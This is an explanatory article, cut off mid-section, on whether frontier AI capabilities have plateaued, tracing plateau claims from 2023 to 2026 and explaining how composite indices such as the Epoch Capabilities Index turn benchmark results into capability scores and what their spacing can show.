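# Have frontier AI capabilities plateaued? Composite capability indices and what a flat score shows

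## Benchmarks, frontier models and the claim of a plateau

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a plateau means that the rate of improvement has fallen to near zero and stayed there. New models keep appearing, but the best of them is hardly better than the best of a year or two before. Commentators have declared a plateau several times since 2023, sometimes because a new product disappointed them and sometimes because the highest test scores had stopped rising for a few months. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), such as those that run OpenAI's ChatGPT. An LLM learns from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives it, and with further training it can also write software, solve mathematical problems and operate a computer.

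Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of 338 original mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model may reason at length and run its own code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. Its score is the percentage of all problems it answers correctly.

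A frontier model is one whose capability is at or near the highest reached at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is nowhere near the frontier now. Many recent frontier models are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was an early example. Reasoning models can become more accurate by using more computing time on each question, whereas earlier models improved mainly because developers made them larger and trained them on more text.

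### Why a single benchmark cannot show a long trend

Every benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from each end of the range. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older and far easier test, although o3 is the better model. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart.

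Benchmarks can saturate quickly. In July 2025, the best model on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, scored 6.3%, solving three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI had kept private (Wolf 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Several other leading models scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, missing one of the 41 private problems then in the set (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

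The first and last scores in this series come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven others, so the early scores may be somewhat too low. But the correction cannot account for much of the rise. Even with credit for all twelve corrected problems, the best model of July 2025 would have scored a little over a third.

On a chart of Tier 4 alone, the line would stay near zero until mid-2025, climb steeply, and then stay level just under 100% from late 2026. Neither flat stretch would be evidence that models had stopped improving. This benchmark is not unusual. *Technical Performance* (2026), the benchmark chapter of the yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that models now take only months to saturate tests that the designers expected to stay hard for years.

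### What exactly might level off

A plateau differs from a slowdown, which is a lasting fall to a lower rate of growth that is still above zero. Suppose a measure of capability has been rising by 15 points a year. If it keeps rising at about that rate, growth is steady. If the rate drops to 5 points a year and stays there, that is a slowdown. If it drops to a point or less a year and stays there, that is a plateau. The drop has to last in both cases, because a flat spell of a few months can occur during steady growth, a slowdown or a plateau.

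People who speak of a plateau may mean that benchmark scores, the capabilities behind them, or the models' usefulness at work have stopped rising. Capability can grow while the score on a saturated benchmark stays flat, and a score can rise without any gain in capability, for instance when a model has seen the test questions during its training. Higher scores also need not make a model more useful at work. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of LLMs, said in 2025 that he did not hear many companies calling that year's models much more useful than those of 2024, although the newer ones did better on benchmarks. Newport quotes the remark in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* Marcus based it on what he had heard from companies, not on a survey, but benchmark results could not refute it because they do not measure usefulness at work.

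### A short history of plateau claims

In 2023 the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told a German newspaper that this kind of AI had "reached a plateau". The first claim based on inside information came in November 2024, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that improvement in OpenAI's GPT models appeared to be slowing. The report concerned an unreleased model code-named Orion. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* reproduces a passage saying that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. TechCrunch's summary, *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement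 slowdown* (2024), adds that Orion might not even be reliably better at coding and that OpenAI was running short of new training data.

The original report was about one method, pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers had scaled it up for years by enlarging both the model and the text. Other writers made broader claims. The Decoder wrote in *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* that language model development "seems to have hit a ceiling". Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, saw mounting evidence that an era of "explosive, exponential AI growth may be coming to an end".

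OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues estimate its capability at 2.09, on a scale where GPT-4 is at 1.60. They put the reasoning model o1, which was already on the market, at 2.28, and o3, which came out two months after GPT-4.5, at 2.51. OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o, estimated at 1.77, so training an existing model to reason brought a gain of about 0.5, as much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reporters seem to have been right that pretraining was improving models less than OpenAI had hoped. Those who inferred a ceiling for the field were wrong, because developers had found another way to improve their models. According to the Marketing AI Institute, an OpenAI employee replied within a day or so of the report that developers could now scale both the training of a model and the computing time it spends on an answer.

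Marcus's position was narrower than the headlines. In February 2025, Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling, which means adding ever more data and chips, had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. One can accept that and still expect rapid improvement by other means.

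The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 set off a second and louder round of claims that AI had plateaued. Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". In *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?* (11 August), Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote that its main novelty seemed to be a router, which decides which of several models should handle a question and how much effort to put into it. He suggested that this might be an admission that LLMs had little room left to improve on the way to AGI. He also noted that GPT-5 scored no more than 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, slightly below the 44% claimed for a competitor, Grok 4. Shortly afterwards, Wilkins's *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI* combined Marcus's and Rovatsos's remarks into a general verdict that the technology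 "really isn't getting better".

Part of the disappointment had to do with the router. Willison (2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who observed that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. GPT-5 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking at its highest effort setting but fell below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Altman said OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release. People who already used o3 also had reason to be less impressed than those who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is more than one unit above GPT-4 but only 0.14 above o3, a model four months older.

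Measurements of longer tasks showed no sign of a plateau. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *The march of AI* reports estimates of two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, and a little over two hours for GPT-5, which was almost exactly on the earlier trend. The following year brought even stronger evidence against a plateau. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from GPT-5 Pro's 13% to near saturation. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the success rate on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on practical computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% by April 2026. Neither result settles Rovatsos's larger question of whether LLMs can lead to AGI.

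People still used the label "peak AI" in 2026, but with weaker support. A typical article, published on the website News Anyway in May 2026, discloses that an AI assistant wrote it and contains obvious errors. It says that improvement was slower than in 2022–2024 but doesn't measure the rate, and it acknowledges that the models of 2026 were significantly more capable than those of eighteen months earlier. If true, these claims would show a slowdown at most. GPT-6 Astra was released four months after the article.

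By then, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), published in April, had made the opposite claim. Its first takeaway is that "AI capability is not plateauing" and "is accelerating". The evidence includes OSWorld, a test of work on ordinary computer programs, where accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. Gains of that size are hard to reconcile with a plateau. They are weaker evidence of acceleration, because a benchmark score tends to rise fastest in the middle of its range, however fast models are improving overall. The report's co-chairs also warn that benchmarks are saturating and that independent tests do not always confirm developers' results.

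### From a flat record to a halt in capability

Composite indices are an attempt to get round the limits of single tests. Such an index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one capability score; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, is the main example. The highest score that any listed model has reached by a given date is the record. When the record barely moves for months, as happened in both 2025 and 2026, it is tempting to conclude that capability has stopped growing. The conclusion follows only with the help of five premises:

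1. The index tracks capability. It starts from test results, and a model that is more capable in general has to come out with a higher number, while one that has merely become better at taking tests should not.

2. Equal steps in score mean equal steps in capability. A record seldom stands perfectly still. Anyone who dismisses a rise of one point as next to nothing assumes that a point at the top of the scale is worth no more than a point further down.

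3. The tests can still register improvement. Enough of the benchmarks behind the index must contain tasks that current models fail and a better model would pass.

4. The flat spell is longer than chance and release timing would produce. Developers bring out major models at intervals, and every score carries some error, so a record climbs in steps even when the growth beneath it is steady.

5. The models scored are the best that exist. An index can include only models that somebody has tested and reported on, and a developer may have a stronger one that it has not released.

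If one of these premises is false, the effect on the conclusion depends on which one. If the tests have run out of hard tasks, the record would look the same however fast capability was rising. If stronger models exist outside the index, the record may be right about what the public can use but wrong about what developers can build. A reader who takes a rapidly rising record as proof of rapid progress relies just as much on the index tracking capability and on its points being of equal size.

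## How a composite capability index is computed

Whether a composite index can meet these conditions depends on how it turns test results into one number. Two widely quoted indices do this quite differently. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of results from tests that every model takes, with weights the firm sets beforehand. The ECI is a statistical estimate. Models may take different tests, and Epoch AI calculates the capability scores that best explain all the results together.

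### A weighted average of fixed tests

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index has nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the total. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the following weights:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for simulated business projects | 15% |
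| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated office software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
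| Science | CritPt (hard subset) | Solve 40 problems with a number, a formula or a program | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer 3,000 knowledge questions without inventing facts | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 questions of reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

The index appears to be a simple average of four category scores. Raschka, who reproduces the index in an online gallery, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category. The average of these scores is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

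AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its main result is an Elo rating, as used in chess, rather than a percentage. Artificial Analysis calculates the rating from pass-or-fail checks and from AI judges' comparisons of two models' work on the same task. An Elo rating has no upper limit and can change when new opponents are added, so Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between zero and one. For example, it has fixed the rating of GPT-5.5, at medium effort, at 1,000. That converts to 25%, which at a weight of 15% adds 3.75 points to the model's total.

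An average like this is easy to check, and readers can look up which tests account for the gap between two models. But a score is meaningful only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 60 on version 4.1 in June 2026, and Claude Opus 5 first with 63 on version 4.1.1 in August. Version 4.3, released in September, updated Terminal-Bench and added AutomationBench-AA. On that version, Fable 5 scored 50 and Opus 5 scored 51, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead with 53.

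No model had become worse, but the leading score went from 60 to 63 to 53, which a reader could have mistaken for AI losing a year's progress over the summer. When all are scored on version 4.3, the two new leaders are two points ahead of Opus 5. Even the small August update raised scores slightly, because the firm had replaced the AI models that grade the answers.

Showing a long trend with a weighted average would require running every old model on the latest tests. This is expensive and would not help much, because a fixed set of tests has the same limits as a single benchmark. Models from 2023, for example, would all score close to zero on the tests in the table above. The ECI does not require every model to take the same tests, so it can use easy tests for older models and hard ones for newer models.

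### The curve behind the ECI

The method comes from Ho and colleagues. They assumed that each model has one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, both on the same scale. A model far below the difficulty of a benchmark should score about 0%, and a model far above it about 100%. Between these extremes the score should rise roughly in proportion to capability. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, joins the three parts smoothly:

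expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should score above 50%, and a less capable one below.

The slope determines how quickly the score rises as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To get from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models that are both close to 145, while WeirdML can still distinguish models that are much further apart. A benchmark tends to have a steep slope if its tasks are all about equally hard and a shallow slope if it mixes easy and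 hard tasks.

The formula comes from item response theory. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains that psychologists developed the theory to distinguish a person's ability from the difficulty of a test. A mark of 80% may mean that the student is good or that the exam was easy. If enough students sit more than one exam, it is possible to estimate both ability and difficulty, and to compare students who never sat the same exam. Ability is a "latent trait", which means that nobody can observe it directly and it has to be inferred from the answers.

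Item response theory normally works with single questions, each of which a student gets right or wrong. Ho and colleagues used the average score on a whole benchmark instead, because results on individual questions are not available for many benchmarks. This let them include more tests, but it also means that if someone split a benchmark at random into two halves and entered them separately, the same questions would count double.

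#### An illustrative example

Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and that their difficulties are 140 and 160. (These are invented numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.) The formula gives the following expected scores for two models:

| | Benchmark of difficulty 140 | Benchmark of difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability 150 | 73% | 27% |
| Model with capability 160 | 88% | 50% |

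The same ten points of capability add 15 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 23 on the harder one, because the better model is already approaching the flat upper end of the easier benchmark's curve.

The formula also works in reverse, giving a model's capability from its score. Suppose a third model has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 73%. On a slope of 0.1, that score corresponds to a capability 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, which puts the model at 170. The formula then predicts that it would score about 95% on the easier benchmark. The model can be placed on the same scale because other models took both benchmarks, and their results show how much harder the second one is. For example, the model at 150 scored 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one, so on this slope their difficulties are 20 points apart.

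A capability estimate from a single test is sensitive to small changes in the score, especially near the top of the curve. If the third model had scored 78% instead of 73%, its estimated capability would be about 173 instead of 170. On the harder benchmark, increasing a score from 95% to 98% would raise the estimate from 189 to 199, and on a small test that difference in score may be only one or two questions.

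A real model can also score very differently on different benchmarks. In data Epoch AI published on interpreting the index, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

### Fitting the curves to incomplete results

In the example the difficulties and slopes were known, but in practice Epoch AI has only the benchmark scores and has to estimate everything else from them. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which makes 6,802 possible pairs, and they had scores for 1,324 of them, slightly under a fifth. They left the missing scores blank instead of guessing them. Each known score is evidence about one model and one benchmark, and the computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

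The fit works only if different models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If one group of models had been tested only on easy benchmarks and another only on hard ones, the data could not show how far apart the groups were. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. An old model and a new one need not share any benchmark, as long as a chain of models in between connects them. For instance, GPT-4 and o1 were tested on some of the same benchmarks, as were o1 and GPT-5. Each link carries some error, so a comparison across many years is less certain than one between models tested on the same benchmarks.

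Ho and colleagues used least squares. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, and compares the scores the formula predicts with the real ones. It then adjusts the values until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. A prediction of 73% where the real score was 70% adds 0.03 squared, or 0.0009, to the sum, and an error twice as large adds four times as much. The calculation takes a few seconds.

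The sum also contains a penalty on large values, which statisticians call regularisation. Without it, the estimated capability of a model that scores 100% on everything it takes would rise without limit, because a higher value always fits its results slightly better. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the penalty used in the index before late 2026 as 0.1 times the sum of all the squared values, divided by the number of values to be estimated. With as many models and benchmarks as in the original paper, each squared value would be multiplied by about 0.0004. A value of 2 would then add as much to the sum as an error of four percentage points on a single score. This is enough to stop a value from rising indefinitely, but it should hardly affect a model with a good number of middling results.

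The calculation does not use models' release dates, developers' names or training compute. Ho and colleagues nevertheless found that estimated capabilities rose roughly linearly over the years. A method that assumed a trend would be of little use for testing whether the trend has stopped.

Using a single number per model, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. The remaining errors are partly systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different skills, and they suggest giving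 each model several capability scores as a next step.

### What goes into the table

Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales all scores to make them comparable. A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with four options gets about 25%, so Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* sets the level of random guessing to zero. A raw score of 40% on such a test would enter the index as 20%. Where a benchmark has a known share of faulty questions, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that the highest achievable result counts as 100%. In the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, 40% of the problems had errors, so a raw score of 30% now counts as 50%. If a model has results on both the old and the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only the corrected one.

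Most models can run at several levels of effort, and the results can differ widely. Epoch AI used to score each setting separately, but in 2026, as Aigazine reported, it changed to one capability score per model. It now takes the highest score on each benchmark across all settings and all companies that host the model, provided the versions share a name and a release date. This is meant to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Because the benchmark results may come from different settings, the capability score can reflect a combination that no user ever runs. A model that many people have tested in many ways also has more chances of a lucky high result than one with a single run per benchmark.

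A model needs at least four benchmark scores to receive an ECI. Under the method Epoch AI adopted in November 2026, at least four must fall between 10% and 90% after the adjustments. A model that meets this requirement keeps its other scores, including those near 0% or 100%. The rule exists because, as the arithmetic in the example above shows, models with widely different capabilities get nearly the same score at the ends of the curve. Four scores of 99% would therefore reveal little except that the tests were too easy.

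### Two anchors for an arbitrary scale

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave them unchanged. The data alone can therefore determine the order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not the zero point or the size of a unit.

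Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. The estimates mentioned earlier, such as 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, are on this raw scale. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A model whose raw score is halfway between those two gets 140, and one as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 170.

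The ECI has no maximum score, and a score of 150 is not a percentage or a count of anything. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves, but says that in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This follows from the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, and does not depend on the choice of anchors. A comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described a "rough plan" to maintain the anchors as new benchmarks came in, but the current documentation says that Epoch AI may revisit them.

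### Margins of error

A capability score is an estimate, and Epoch AI publishes a range with it. In its September 2026 table, o3 has an ECI of 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51. The methods for calculating such ranges have changed over time.

Ho and colleagues set the error bar for a model's capability by moving the estimate away from its best-fit value until the total error of the fit had grown by 5%. The bar shows roughly how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it does not give the probability that the true value lies within it.

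The domain-specific versions of the ECI, which cover fields such as mathematics, use a method called the bootstrap to calculate a 90% interval for each score. For a model with results on eight benchmarks, the computer draws eight results at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some results can appear more than once and others not at all. It then estimates the model's capability from this new list. After thousands of repetitions, it discards the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the estimates, and the range of those left is the 90% interval. The interval is wide if the score depends heavily on which benchmarks the model happened to take.

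In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the general index to a Bayesian method, which produces thousands of plausible sets of values instead of one best value for each quantity. Sets appear in proportion to how well they agree with the data. The published ECI is the average over these sets, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), Epoch AI made the change because the new method gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models.

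In Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. Readers could not have worked out these probabilities from the published intervals, because two models' scores can share errors. If the method overestimates the difficulty of a benchmark used to test both models, for example, both scores will be too high, but the gap between them may still be about right.

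The new Bayesian method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight, whereas least squares weights every score equally. It also sets the expected error lower near the ends of the curve. If results on a benchmark typically miss the prediction by 10 percentage points around the middle, the expected error is 6 points at a predicted score of 90% and 2 points at 99%.

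The new method uses a beta distribution, which cannot handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces these scores with 0.1% and 99.9%. It could just as well have chosen 99.5% or 99.99% as the upper cut-off. The choice matters because the calculation uses the logarithm of the distance to 100%. Within days of the change, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the resulting capability scores depend on this cut-off. The problem is likely to affect the strongest models most, since they have the most perfect scores.

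The change of method made little difference to the general picture. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores moved by about one point on average among models stronger than GPT-4. The close agreement between two reasonable methods is some reassurance about the index, although both use the same formula and the same benchmark results. The size of the shift also means that a one-point difference between two models could be a product of the method.

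### Why old scores move

Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together and recalculates whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026 and at 169 in November. The change of method and new results may each explain part of the difference, but the published figures do not separate their effects.

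In the invented example above, the third model scored 73% on the harder benchmark, whose difficulty was 160, so its index score was 170. Suppose several new models then take both benchmarks, and their results show that the harder one is only 17 points above the easier one, not 20. The harder benchmark's difficulty falls to 157, so the third model's index score falls to 167.

This kind of correction is most likely for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When a benchmark first appears, most models score close to zero on it, which shows that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty in these cases. The estimate becomes more reliable once some models have reached the steep part of the curve. The strongest models' scores depend most on the hardest benchmarks, so those scores are the most likely to be revised later.

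A change in an anchor's results can shift the scores of all the non-anchor models. If GPT-5 does unexpectedly well on a newly added benchmark and the raw distance between the two anchors grows by 5%, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, but a model that stood at 170 drops to about 168. Because their scores are fixed, the anchors also have no margin of error. GPT-5's true position is as uncertain as any other model's, but that uncertainty is included in the other models' margins of error.

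Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same edition of the index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, set a new record with a score of 174. That was 7 points above Astra's September score, but only 5 points above Astra's score in the November edition, which put both models through the same calculation. Mixing editions can thus create part of an apparent jump or standstill. The problem is more severe with the Artificial Analysis index, where a new version lowered the same model's score by about ten points. ECI scores usually shift only slightly between editions, and each new edition also recalculates the old models' scores, so a complete and consistent series is always available.

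### Who chooses the benchmarks

Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks in the ECI, and generally looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Google DeepMind funded the original paper, and members of its safety team helped write it, but the index is an independent product, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The code is public.

The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks. By September 2026 it had 59, with scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and a set of chess puzzles. Scores for another 32 come from independent leaderboards, and scores for the remaining 14, mostly older tests such as WinoGrande, come from the developers' own reports. Developers may publish only the results that make their models look good. Epoch AI and the leaderboards reduce this bias by publishing results whatever the outcome.

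The list contains roughly eight benchmarks each for mathematics, programming, and general or scientific knowledge, but the three fields do not have equal weight. Many of the knowledge tests are old and easy, and recent models are on the flat upper end of their curves. With the illustrative slope of 0.1, models with capabilities of 200 and 210 should score 99.8% and 99.9% on a benchmark of difficulty 140, scores too close to tell them apart. On a benchmark of difficulty 200, their expected scores are 50% and 73%. For frontier models, the ECI therefore depends mainly on the hard tests, many of which concern advanced mathematics, programming and long tasks on a computer. For a model from 2023, it depends much more on general knowledge and simple reasoning.

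The weights also differ between models of the same age. If one model has results on six programming tests and two other tests, and its rival has results on two programming tests and six others, their scores summarise different skills. The Artificial Analysis index avoids this problem because every model takes all nine tests. However, the firm has to choose the weights, and no measurement can show that programming should count for 25% instead of 15%. The firm uses different weights for other purposes. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives AA-Briefcase a 30% weight in the finance and accounting index, twice its weight in the general index.

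Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Entering a benchmark in several parts strengthens such a tendency. FrontierMath, for instance, counts as two benchmarks, one for Tiers 1–3 and one for Tier 4. The split is reasonable because Tier 4 is much harder, but it also gives research-level mathematics more influence on the score.

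Domain-specific versions of the index help show how much the choice of tests matters. Epoch AI keeps each test's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only the tests from one field. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a model with a general score of 160 would be expected to, and less well elsewhere. These versions cannot show whether mathematics is advancing faster than programming, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

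The general ECI includes very few tests of some skills, such as cybersecurity (finding and exploiting weaknesses in software). Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to produce a separate cybersecurity score. A developer could therefore make great progress in cybersecurity with little change in the general ECI.

METR's time-horizon results, which are especially important in debates about the pace of progress, are now one of the index's 59 entries. They earlier served as an outside check on the method. Steady growth in both the ECI and METR's measurements would therefore no longer be fully independent evidence of progress.

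## What a difference of one point means

In the November 2026 edition of the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 is five points above GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5 is twenty points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores rank the four models and also make the gap between the older pair four times as large as the gap between the newer pair. The ranking is much easier to defend than the ratio, but claims about a plateau depend mostly on the size of gaps.

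### Order and distance

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show that one runner beat another, but not whether the gap was a second or a minute. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts. Degrees Celsius are an interval scale because warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change in temperature as warming from 20 to 30.

An ordinal scale is enough to show that progress has stopped completely, because it shows whether any new model is better than the best old one. If the top score is still rising, progress has plateaued only if the latest gains are small compared with earlier ones. Judging whether progress has plateaued in this sense, or is accelerating, means comparing the sizes of gains, which requires an interval scale.

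An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the best models of five successive years score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The table also gives a logarithmic version of these scores, which is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the score, and a squared version, which is the square of the score divided by 10.

| Year | Original score | Logarithmic version | Squared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
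| 2 | 20 | 130 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 148 | 90 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 50 | 170 | 250 |

All three columns rank the models in the same order. The yearly gain is constant in the original scores, shrinks from 30 to 10 in the logarithmic version, and grows from 30 to 90 in the squared version. Someone who knows only that each model is better than the last has no reason to prefer one column to another.

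### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that every current measure of AI has this problem. He starts from the premise that "exponential progress" and "hitting the wall" are claims about amounts, so they require an interval scale of capability.

His next premise is that two links connect a test result to capability. The first is between the result and whatever the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions. The second is between that skill and what people care about, such as being good at maths. Loose links are enough for a ranking, so a person who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than a person who gets 4. Measuring how much better requires both links to be almost exact, and nobody would conclude from those marks that one person is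 50% better at maths. Sprinting is a rare case in which both links hold, since someone who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. Football is more typical, because running speed has an exact unit but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to it.

Lewis then examines the measures of AI and finds none with a tight enough pair of links. The relation between a benchmark score and capability could have almost any shape. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. For scientific breakthroughs, most of the value may lie in getting from zero to a low success rate. Elo ratings do have true intervals, but only for the chance of winning. The best chess programs would never lose to a human, but that doesn't make them infinitely better at chess. Lewis thinks the spacing of ECI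 scores comes from the curve its designers assumed. He concludes that existing numbers can show roughly which models are better, but not by how much.

One commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that temperature was not simple either. Thermometers that rely on different physical effects agree only at the points where their makers force them to, and scientists accept a scale because it helps predict things they care about. Lewis also discusses thermometers, and thinks AI might eventually get a theory that does the same job, but it does not have one yet. Another commenter objected that the ECI and METR's time horizon show the same progress in different units, because steady gains in a rating of this kind are equivalent to exponential growth in the odds of success. This is true, but it supports Lewis, who observes almost the same thing at the start of his essay, because it means the same progress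 can look like a straight line or explosive growth. A third commenter wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis.

Lewis concedes that people can often rank gaps by size even when they cannot measure them, and that capability is closer to being linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. According to Epoch AI, the ECI record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If it rose by only half a point in the following year, steady progress would require a point at the top of the scale to be worth 28 times as much as a point just below, which would make the scale very strange. Uncertainty about the units is a much greater obstacle to claims that progress has slowed by a third or sped up by half than to claims of a plateau.

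### What fixes the spacing of the ECI

The best defence of the ECI is that its points have a definite meaning within the logistic model. On a given benchmark, a gain of one point multiplies the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks by the same factor, wherever on the scale the gain occurs. The factor depends on the benchmark's slope and is about 1.08 for WeirdML and 1.23 for ARC-AGI. If a model that solves half of a benchmark's tasks gains one point, its score should therefore rise to 52% on WeirdML or 55% on ARC-AGI.

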